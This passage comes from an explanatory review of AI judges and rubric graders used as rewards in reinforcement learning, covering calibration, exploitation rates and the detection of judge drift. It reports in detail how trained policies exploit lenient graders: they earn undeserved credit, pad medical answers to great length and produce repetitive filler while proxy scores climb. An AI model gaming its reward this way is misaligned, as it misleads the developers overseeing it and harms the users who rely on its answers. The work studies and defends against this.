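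Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading output more chances to steer the verdict, and that training on verdicts alone may teach a model to ignore superficial features of the text. The experiment can't separate these explanations from other differences between the graders. xVerify-3B-Ia has twice as many parameters as the grader that failed, its developers trained it on different data, and it was more accurate on the fixed test. The general-verifier model also writes out its reasoning, yet it trained better policies than the rules did.

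A small average gap also leaves some errors undetected, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. If half the answers are correct and a grader misjudges 4% of each half, its average reward equals the true accuracy. Gupta and Joshi therefore advise researchers to measure both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

### A judge calibrated once on other models' answers

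Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a judge that doesn't see the reference answer. The judge, a model of about 27 billion parameters, reads a problem and a response and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders, average the results, and convert the average p into a corrected probability r:

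r = σ(a · ln[p / (1 − p)] + b)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept both values fixed. With a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71.

They then used r as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. They also automatically checked every output against the reference answer, without using the result in the reward. This gave them gold labels for all 25,600 outputs in each run, none of which came from the models in the calibration set.

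To find out whether the probabilities were still accurate, they used expected calibration error (ECE). The calculation sorts outputs into bins by predicted probability, here ten bins of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of correct outputs:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × |average prediction − share correct|

For example, suppose 60% of outputs have an average prediction of 0.90 and are correct 80% of the time, while the other 40% have an average prediction of 0.20 and are correct 25% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

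For comparison, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a second policy with a judge that used the same underlying model and calibration data. This judge took its probabilities directly from the model's next-word predictions, without the extra training that had turned the first judge into a decision model.

| | Decision model | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on the calibration answers | 0.048 | 0.062 |
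| ECE on the policy's outputs | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Brier score on the policy's outputs | 0.077 | 0.106 |

The two judges look almost equally good on the calibration answers, but the second judge's error was nearly twice the first's on the policy's outputs. The figures in the first row make both judges look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers fitted a and b to the same answers.

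The decision model's average reward stayed below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, and the gap hardly changed. If the policy had been exploiting the decision model, the reward would have risen relative to accuracy. The policy's score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training directly on the answer key. Training on random rewards gave 72.8%, so not just any reward would have worked.

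A low ECE doesn't show that a judge can tell good outputs from bad. A judge that gave every output the same probability, equal to the overall share of correct answers, would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), penalizes such a judge. A higher ECE also doesn't necessarily mean worse training. The training algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for the same problem, so a judge that undervalues all the responses equally doesn't affect training. The policy trained with the second judge reached 75.5% on MATH500, and the difference between the two policies could be due to chance.

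The calibration held less well on difficult problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy on 1,758 problems that the original policy usually failed. The judge's average probability on these was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, and the ECE was 0.11. The judge had been slightly too cautious on the full set of problems and was now overconfident. A likely reason is that the mix of correct and incorrect answers differed. In the calibration set 36% were correct, while the original policy solved about two-thirds of the full set's problems in at least half of its attempts. The two errors could cancel if a team pooled easy and hard problems, so it should calculate the gap between the judge's average probability and the share of correct answers separately for each level of difficulty.

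Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting a and b on about 100 labelled hard answers. They had not yet tried this on mathematics. On programming problems, where the calibration from mathematics also transferred poorly, refitting with 100 new labels reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

This evidence is encouraging, but the experiment was short. Each configuration had a single run on mathematics, lasting 100 steps on the full set of problems and 50 on the hard ones, and the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy. The policy in the main case produced 8,192 responses per iteration, or about 3.7 million by the time its reward separated from the gold score, which is more than 100 times the 25,600 produced here. A longer run or a stronger policy might reveal errors that these outputs did not.

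### Equal accuracy, different training

The fixed tests above count all mistakes equally, but in training a mistake's effect depends on where it occurs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied this with judges that compare two short stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The gold scores came from a larger model that the researchers had trained on Reddit votes. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with this model more often than the verdict-only judges did, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons.

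Training a judge for longer could also make it a worse source of reward. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold source on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps of its own training and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

The policies learned by direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the other. Let Δ be the policy's log-probability margin in favour of the response that the gold source prefers, measured relative to a fixed reference policy. Raychev and colleagues show that reversing one label changes the gradient of the training loss by

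β∇Δ

where β is a constant and ∇Δ is the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to increase that margin. Training moves against the gradient, so the wrong label pushes the policy away from the better response. The size and direction of the push differ from pair to pair, and a count of mistakes contains neither.

Two judges with the same accuracy on a fixed test can have opposite effects in training. In an invented example, 10% of the test pairs contain exactly one story with a stock opening line, and the gold source always prefers the other story. Judge A errs at random on 10% of all pairs, while Judge B errs on every pair with one stock opening and on no others, so both agree with the gold source 90% of the time. A policy trained on Judge A's verdicts still learns to avoid the stock opening, though more slowly than it would from the gold source, because Judge A penalizes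 it in nine of ten such pairs, whereas Judge B rewards it in all of them.

| Share of the policy's stories with the stock opening | Pairs with exactly one such story | Judge A's agreement | Judge B's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 90% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 90% | 90.5% |

In the last row, Judge B's agreement has recovered because nearly all stories now share the flaw, so few pairs can expose it. In a spot check on pairs of current outputs, the judge would appear as accurate as at the start, even though it had already made the stories worse. Comparing current outputs with a fixed set of reference stories avoids this, because Judge B would then be wrong whenever it compared a story that has a stock opening with one that doesn't.

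Two judges can also leave the policy with different training data, because Raychev and colleagues' system has the judge compare each pair in both orders and discards the pair if the verdicts cancel out. The researchers present both effects as possible reasons for their results but did not measure how much each contributed. Their judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself did harm.

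Their gold scores need the same caution as GPT-4o's. The gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, like the judges that came out ahead, and it belonged to the same model family. In one configuration, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of the pairs, too few to confirm the ranking. The researchers did not ask human readers to compare the stories.

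## Rubric graders in medical and science training

Many questions in medicine and science have no short reference answer for a checker to match. To train a policy on them, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and a language model decides which criteria a response meets. Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The reward is

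R = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

where each weight counts by its size, without the minus sign. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and the response mentions only two warning signs:

| Criterion | Weight | Expert | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to call a doctor at once if the baby is under three months old | 5 | Met | Met |
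| Names at least three warning signs | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends a medicine without asking the baby's age | −2 | Avoided | Avoided |

The reward is (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7, under the expert's verdicts and 1.0 under the grader's. The training rubrics in the two main experiments below have 25 to 30 criteria on average, so one mistaken credit changes the reward only slightly, but a policy can receive many.

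### A weak grader, a strong grader and a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts and, separately, on science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated criteria. In each domain, they trained the model once with a weak grader and once with a strong one, keeping the other settings the same. A panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, produced the gold scores using the same rubrics and instructions, so any difference between the proxy and gold scores had to come from the verdicts.

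To choose the two graders, Mahmoud and colleagues collected the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each domain and compared each candidate's verdicts with the panel's majority vote:

| Grader | Domain | Agreement with panel | Only the grader accepts | Only the panel accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
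| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The weak grader wasn't an artificial choice. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run, and training needs a verdict on every criterion of every response.

The paper calls the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but they are shares of all criteria, which is why each row adds up to about 100%. These shares make the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, look better than it was, because the untrained policy met few criteria. The panel gave the policy a medical score of about 0.25. If the panel accepted 25 of every 100 criteria, GPT-4o-mini credited about 28 (25 − 7 + 10), and 10 of those credits, more than a third, were wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives 5 wrong credits out of 27, a little under a fifth. GPT-4o-mini's 83% agreement with the panel was thus compatible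 with a large share of undeserved reward before training had begun.

### The exploitation rate

During training, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy every 25 steps on 300 prompts that it had not trained on. They wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned was real. Their exploitation rate looks only at newly credited criteria, those that the training grader accepts now but rejected at the previous checkpoint:

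exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

An invented example with five criteria shows how it works:

| Criterion | Weight | Grader, previous checkpoint | Grader, now | Panel models that accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Rejects | Accepts | 3 |
| B | 4 | Rejects | Accepts | 0 |
| C | 3 | Rejects | Accepts | 1 |
| D | 2 | Accepts | Accepts | 0 |
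| E | 6 | Accepts | Accepts | 3 |

Criteria A, B and C are new credits with a total weight of 12. The whole panel rejects only B, which has a weight of 4, so the rate is 4/12, or 33%. C doesn't count as an error because one panel model accepts it. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds, which holds only if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct. D is also credited by mistake, but the rate leaves it out because the credit isn't new. The policy still receives reward for D, so a team that wants to know the total undeserved reward also needs the ordinary gap between proxy and gold.

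Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The proxy score climbed steeply throughout, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical prompts with the same weak grader, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

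Average agreement would have shown much less of this. Suppose the grader and the panel agree on 830 of 1,000 criteria, and over the next 25 steps the policy gains 40 new credits on criteria that both had rejected. If 39% of the new credits are wrong, agreement falls to about 81.4%. If 65% are wrong, it falls to 80.4%. This one-point difference is easy to miss among 1,000 verdicts, most of which concern things the policy could or could not do all along, even though in the second case most of the apparent improvement over those 25 steps is not real.

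A high rate can occur without exploitation. The policy writes a new response at each checkpoint, so some criteria will switch from rejected to accepted by chance, and an imperfect grader will be wrong about some of these. In medicine, the strong grader's rate is 15% to 21%. A fifth of its credits were already wrong before training, so a constant error rate would produce roughly the same result.

The rate can also rise because real progress is slowing. If each interval adds 20 wrong credits while the number of deserved ones falls from 30 to 10, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. This may explain part of the rise under the weak grader, since the panel's score had almost stopped improving. A team that records the number of wrong new credits alongside the rate can tell whether wrong credits are increasing or deserved ones are decreasing. In either case, further training against that grader does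 little good.

### What the policy exploited

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 describe why the grader was wrong. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them, as with the two warning signs in the fever example. In another 35%, the grader credited a claim or an explanation that the response only implied. In the remaining 29%, the response covered the right topic but left out the specific point the criterion required.

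The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and those proportions barely changed during training. In the previous case, the answer grader failed on bare symbols and gibberish, which its test set didn't contain. Here the errors that the policy came to rely on were of types present from the start, and training made them more common. An expert who read the grader's early mistakes could have found all three types and tightened the grading instructions. However, the types are broad, and the instructions to GPT-5.4 forbade any mention of the subject matter, so a new trick within one type would not have shown up.

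Mahmoud and colleagues checked the result outside their own rubrics using 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, and a different grading model, GPT-4.1. The policy trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4 to 29.3 out of 100 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about 19% of its gain. The paper's text gives 25%, but its own scores do not support that figure. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still at 31.6 at step 450.

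The decline is small, and each configuration had only one run. At the end of training, the policy trained with the weak grader was still much better than the untrained one. But a developer who watched only the proxy score would have trained for another 250 steps and ended with a slightly worse policy.

In this experiment, the test on the untrained policy's responses identified the better grader, unlike the fixed test of answer graders in the previous case. But Mahmoud and colleagues trained with only two graders, and the two were far apart, so the result is little help in choosing between graders with, say, 90% and 92% agreement.

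### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Running three frontier models on every test response is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a second measure, the self-internalization gap, which they calculate from the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and measure how probable each response y is with and without the rubric:

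Δ = average of [ℓ(y | prompt) − ℓ(y | prompt and rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of one. If a response averages −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, Δ is −0.3. On average Δ can't be above zero, because the policy generates the responses with the rubric. Δ approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

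In each of the four runs, the correlation between Δ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. More usefully, the two peaked within 100 steps of each other, whereas the proxy score was highest at or near the end of every run. With the weak grader in medicine, both Δ and the panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy. For the largest policy, Δ peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400.

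The measure depends on the policy writing good responses when it has the rubric, which it did from the start. Given the rubric, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine, about twice what any checkpoint of the weak-grader run scored without it. Its score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. Longer responses don't explain the result, because length grew more under the weak grader, while Δ moved towards zero for longer under the strong one.

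The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will be highly correlated. The matching peaks are better evidence, but they are imprecise. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score stayed between 0.36 and 0.38 from step 200 onwards, so small random differences could move its highest point by 100 steps or more. Δ also doesn't measure the grader's accuracy. A team can use it to see that the policy has stopped moving towards the rubric, but will still have to find out whether the grader is at fault or the policy has learned what it can.

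### A proxy score that rises while the gold score falls

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a larger decline. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on two other benchmarks with different rubrics, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses to give a proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run, graded the same responses to give a gold score.

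In medicine, the gold and proxy scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak by step 600. Gao and colleagues had measured the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

At step 600 Yang and colleagues compared the two models' verdicts on each desirable criterion. The last two rows of this table follow from the others:

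| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Training grader accepts | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Gold judge accepts | 48.7% | 46.0% |
| Only the training grader accepts | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| Only the gold judge accepts | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Agreement | 56% | 56% |
| Kappa | 0.14 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o-mini had agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 76% to 83% of criteria. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the policy, rubrics and gold source differ, but a kappa of 0.14 means the grader's agreement was little better than chance. The grader accepted almost everything, and late in the medical run the policy earned an average reward of 98% on the training prompts, which left little room to distinguish one response from another. Li and colleagues treat this loss of contrast as a failure in its own right, because the training algorithm learns from differences between responses to the same prompt.

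Some of the damage was visible without a gold judge. Late in the science run, every response reached the maximum length, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Response lengths are easy to record and would have given a warning.

### Can a biased gold judge produce these curves?

A sceptic could object that the gold judge is simply harsher than the training grader. Yang and colleagues answer that a fixed bias would shift a curve up or down without bending it. Let Q be the true quality of the policy's responses and b each judge's bias:

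proxy score = Q + b₁

gold score = Q + b₂

If b₁ and b₂ stay constant, both scores change by exactly as much as Q does, so one can't fall while the other rises.

The argument also works for a more realistic kind of fixed bias. If a grader has constant error rates, the correction formula that Lee and colleagues recommend also works in reverse. When the policy truly meets a share q of the criteria, the grader will accept

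false-positive rate + (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate) × q

This share rises with q for any grader that does better than guessing. The scores of two such graders must therefore move in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose the proxy has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 5%, and the gold judge has rates of 5% and 30%. If q improves from 30% to 60%, the proxy score rises from 35.5% to 61% and the gold score from 24.5% to 44%. The gap grows from 11 points to 17, even though the policy has improved and neither grader's error rates have changed. Yang and colleagues are therefore right to disregard the size of the gap and rely on the curves moving in opposite directions.

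A grader's average bias can change during training even if the grader itself does not. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) model a grader's score as true quality plus noise plus a bias that depends on the response. To test the effect, they added a bonus of 0.5 to the score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself or certain words. If 2% of responses have the feature, the average bias is 0.01. If training raises this to 80%, the average bias is 0.40. In six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell.

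The gold judge is open to the same effect in the other direction. Suppose the proxy score has risen by 9 points and the gold score has fallen by 3. Three explanations fit equally well:

| Change in true quality | Change in the proxy's bias | Change in the gold judge's bias |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | +12 | 0 |
| 0 | +9 | −3 |
| +9 | 0 | −12 |

In the last row, the policy has improved and the gold judge is wrong. This could happen if, for example, the policy's answers had become longer and the judge penalised long answers more than an expert would. The two curves show that the biases have moved apart by 12 points, but not which of them moved.

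Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy, so they rely on other evidence, including the repetitive outputs and the kinds of criteria the grader wrongly accepted. This evidence makes the last row of the table unlikely in their case, especially in science. Mahmoud and colleagues' results point the same way, since progress under GPT-4o-mini stalled or reversed according to both their panel and GPT-4.1. But a team that only plots two scores won't have the supporting evidence, which comes from looking at the outputs.

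As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. This raised the gold scores of the 8-billion-parameter policy late in training by up to 2 points in medicine and up to 7 in science.

### How well a panel of models stands in for experts

Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain. The three panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for accepted criteria and the F1 for rejected ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

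Those figures are lower than a gold standard should ideally have, but experts also disagree with one another. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians judged the same 911 items and agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.51 and a similarly averaged F1 of 75.6. The datasets differ, but a score near 80 may be about the highest possible when testing against individual experts.

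More troubling, the panel was no more accurate than the strong training grader it was supposed to check. Measured against the experts' verdicts, that grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 and 74.5, only 4 to 6 points behind. The panel is still useful as a check, because a policy trained against one grader learns that grader's particular mistakes, and an equally accurate panel that makes different mistakes can expose them.

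Unanimity among three models is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families and found that, because they tended to make the same errors, they carried only about as much information as two independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5. A standard formula gives the effective number of votes from n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ:

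effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With three judges and a correlation of 0.24, the average between different models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the result is about two.

Like the human check on GPT-4o in the previous case, the experts' verdicts are limited because none of them concern the trained policy's outputs. The experts judged GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo responses to other prompts, using other rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues say the test supports the panel's general competence at grading, rather than its accuracy in their experiment.

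### What the rubric leaves out

Every comparison so far was reassuring for the strong grader, because the proxy and panel scores stayed close, the exploitation rate was flat, and the policy kept its gains on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare pairs of medical responses, one from the trained policy and one from the untrained policy, without a rubric. The panel preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% of prompts, although it had preferred the trained policy on 85.8% when using the rubric.

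They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight was on things a response should contain, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on errors and other things to avoid. The policy learned to include more. Its responses nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. Even a grader that applied these rubrics perfectly would have rewarded most of this, and so would a gold judge using them.

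*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and used one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to score the responses against two sets of criteria, which separates the effect of the criteria from the effect of the judge. Training raised the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual cases from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered it from 54.1 to 26.0 on a second set, agreed on by physicians, that tests whether the response makes the right decision for the user. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

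The paper attributes this decline to the weighted sum rather than the medical criteria in the training rubrics, because a sum lets many easy extras offset one serious omission. Mahmoud and colleagues had instead blamed rubrics that leave out important faults. When the training criteria kept their exact wording but a response had to meet several of them together to earn credit, the policy recovered about a third of the loss. Whichever explanation is right, the result matters to a team choosing a gold source because the same judge revealed the decline when given a second set of criteria, and a second judge with the original criteria would probably have missed it.

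Judging without a rubric isn't neutral either. Mahmoud and colleagues told the rubric-free judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark down padding, which counts against the kind of response the policy had learned to write. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell much less in the same comparison, by 0.24 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports its own comparison with two judges and no rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained policy, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided. In science, one preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so two teams that each relied on a different judge as their only gold source would have reached clear but opposite conclusions.

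Only experts can settle such a disagreement, but they don't need to label many responses to detect an effect this large. If experts compared 100 pairs of current and original responses without the rubric and preferred the original in 78, the 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 86%, well above an even split.

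## Re-scoring a fixed human-labelled set to see whether the judge has changed

In the training runs above, the grader stayed the same while the policy changed. A team that monitors a live product with a judge behind a provider's API can't be sure the judge has stayed the same. If the judge's average score falls, the product's outputs may have become worse, or the provider may have changed the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* calls this the evaluator-replacement ambiguity. A team that guesses wrong may roll back a good release or dismiss a real decline as a change in the judge.

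*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists many ways the model behind an API can change, including fine-tuning, quantization (storing the model's parameters at lower precision), distillation and new system prompts. Providers offer version-pinned endpoints, which should always serve the same model, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that third parties rarely check them. Its method compares the probabilities a model gives to its next word, and can detect a single step of fine-tuning without any human labels. But a change that small may not affect any of the judge's verdicts. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li proposes a check on the judge's scores.

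### Re-scoring and betting

Before monitoring begins, the team sets aside a fixed group of outputs with human labels, which Li calls anchors. Li's main set-up has 200. Each time five new outputs have arrived, the team picks one anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. The judge gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of several rubrics, a word that Li uses for single qualities such as helpfulness or correctness. For each rubric, the team computes a rescaled gap:

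g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

The rescaled gap is 0.5 when the judge and human agree, and higher when the judge gives the higher score. The baseline q is the original judge's average rescaled gap over all the anchors. If the original judge already scored slightly higher than the humans on average, q is above 0.5, so continuing to do so doesn't count as a change.

To decide whether the gap has moved, Li uses a betting process. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the judge has become more lenient. Each re-scoring multiplies the gambler's money by

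1 + λ(g − q)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the new score. A second gambler bets that the judge has become harsher, using the same formula with a minus sign. Neither may bet so much that the money could fall below zero, which limits λ to 2 when q is 0.5. With R rubrics there are 2R gamblers, and the alarm goes off when any of them reaches

2R / α

where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. With five rubrics and a limit of 5%, the threshold is 10 / 0.05, or 200.

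Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and a new version of the judge scores 0.06 higher on one rubric, which raises the average rescaled gap by 0.03. If scores move in steps of 0.25, this could happen because the judge is one step above the human label on 35% of anchors, one step below on 11%, and equal on the rest. The rescaled gap then has a standard deviation of about 0.08. With a bet of 1.9, a score one step too high multiplies the money by 1.24, and a score one step too low multiplies it by 0.76. The logarithm of the money grows on average by

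0.35 × ln 1.2375 + 0.11 × ln 0.7625 ≈ 0.045

per re-scoring. It has to reach ln 200, or about 5.3, which takes roughly 120 re-scorings. At one re-scoring for every five new outputs, the alarm comes after about 600 outputs.

A team doesn't know the best bet in advance, and with a bet of 0.5 the same alarm would take about 375 re-scorings. Li sets the bet from the earlier gaps, dividing their average deviation from the baseline by their average squared deviation. This may work less well after a long stable period. If the bet uses the whole history and the judge changes after 1,000 stable re-scorings, the bet will still be only about 0.4 after another 100. Li tested only changes that came after 60 re-scorings.

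### Why the number of looks doesn't matter

Each repeat of an ordinary test raises the chance of at least one false alarm. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that a tester who stops at the first p-value below a fixed limit is certain to get a false positive eventually, given unlimited data. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) simulated 10,000 comparisons between two identical options and recomputed a z-test at regular intervals. The share of comparisons that raised a false alarm approached 100%.

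The betting process avoids this because an unchanged judge makes it a fair game. The rescaled gap then averages q, so the multiplier averages 1 whatever the bet. Suppose 1,000 gamblers each start with 1 unit and stop if they reach 200, which raises a false alarm. Their expected total stays at 1,000 units however long they play, so on average at most five can have reached 200. Each gambler's chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 200, a bound known as Ville's inequality (1939). The chance that at least one of ten gamblers raises one is at most 5%. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) traces the approach to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) credits Waudby-Smith and Ramdas with the version for averages of bounded scores, which Li uses.

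The guarantee depends on an exact baseline, which Li has because the experiments replay stored scores. A live judge may score the same item differently each time, so a baseline from a single pass will be slightly inaccurate and the game slightly unfair. Scoring each anchor several times at the start reduces this error.

Li compared the betting process with two older methods on the same stream of re-scored anchors. The first, which Li describes as the industry default, was a z-test on a rolling window of recent gaps, repeated after every re-scoring. The second was the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from the baseline until they pass a threshold. Li set that threshold using 60 separate streams in which nothing changed.

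| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Detected a new judge version | Median outputs before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting process | 3% | 97% | 498 |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 130 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 555 |

The z-test missed the new version in 16 of 60 runs, the same number in which it had already raised a false alarm before the change. It detected the new version quickly in the other 44, but a team that gets false alarms on three-quarters of stable streams will soon ignore the test.

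### Worse outputs or a changed judge

To find out whether the product has got worse, Li runs a separate monitor on new outputs. A cheap judge scores all of them, and the strong judge, the one whose stability is in question, scores about 30%. Another betting process raises a system alarm if the strong judge's average on any rubric, within any topic, has fallen more than 0.05 below its earlier level. A judge that becomes harsher will lower these scores too, and may set off the system alarm before the anchors show anything. Li therefore waits for a further number of outputs, the guard window W, before blaming the product:

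| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| None | Neither alarm goes off |
| Judge | The anchor alarm goes off alone, before the system alarm, or at most W outputs after it |
| System | The system alarm goes off and the anchor alarm does not follow within W outputs |

If the system alarm comes at output 700 and the anchor alarm at output 900, the verdict is "system" with a window of 50 outputs and "judge" with a window of 300. A wider window delays a "system" verdict but does not raise the chance of falsely blaming the judge above its limit.

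Li tested the rule on 1,498 assistant responses from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings on five rubrics. Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs. Any change came after the first 300, and each monitor had a false-alarm limit of 10%. Li first replaced the judge, gemini-3.1-pro, with gemini-3.5-flash, which raised the average score on four of the five rubrics by 0.02 to 0.07. The rule returned the verdict "judge" in all 60 runs. The comparison above gives 97% (58 of 60), probably because it leaves out two alarms that came before the change.

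Detection depended heavily on how many anchors the judge re-scored. Li repeated the experiment with the same settings on Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project:

| Anchors | Re-scoring rate | Re-scorings after the change | Detected, responses | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 per 20 outputs | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 1 per 8 outputs | about 112 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 1 per 5 outputs | 180 | 100% | 83% |

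In the worked example, an alarm takes about 120 re-scorings, which shows why 45 were too few. Li raised the number of anchors and the rate together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But each re-scoring uses one anchor however many there are, so the rate probably accounts for most of the combined effect. A larger set mainly helps by covering more kinds of output.

The system alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't set it off. For a harder test, Li kept the original model but gave it a stricter prompt, telling it to reserve the top score for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered scores on four of the five rubrics by 0.04 to 0.15. In half of the 120 runs, Li also made the product's outputs worse.

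| Guard window | "Judge" verdicts, responses | "Judge" verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 outputs | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The stricter prompt lowered scores more on summaries, so the anchor alarm came sooner. (The paper's abstract gives 240 of 240 for the last figure, but its results table has only 120 such runs.)

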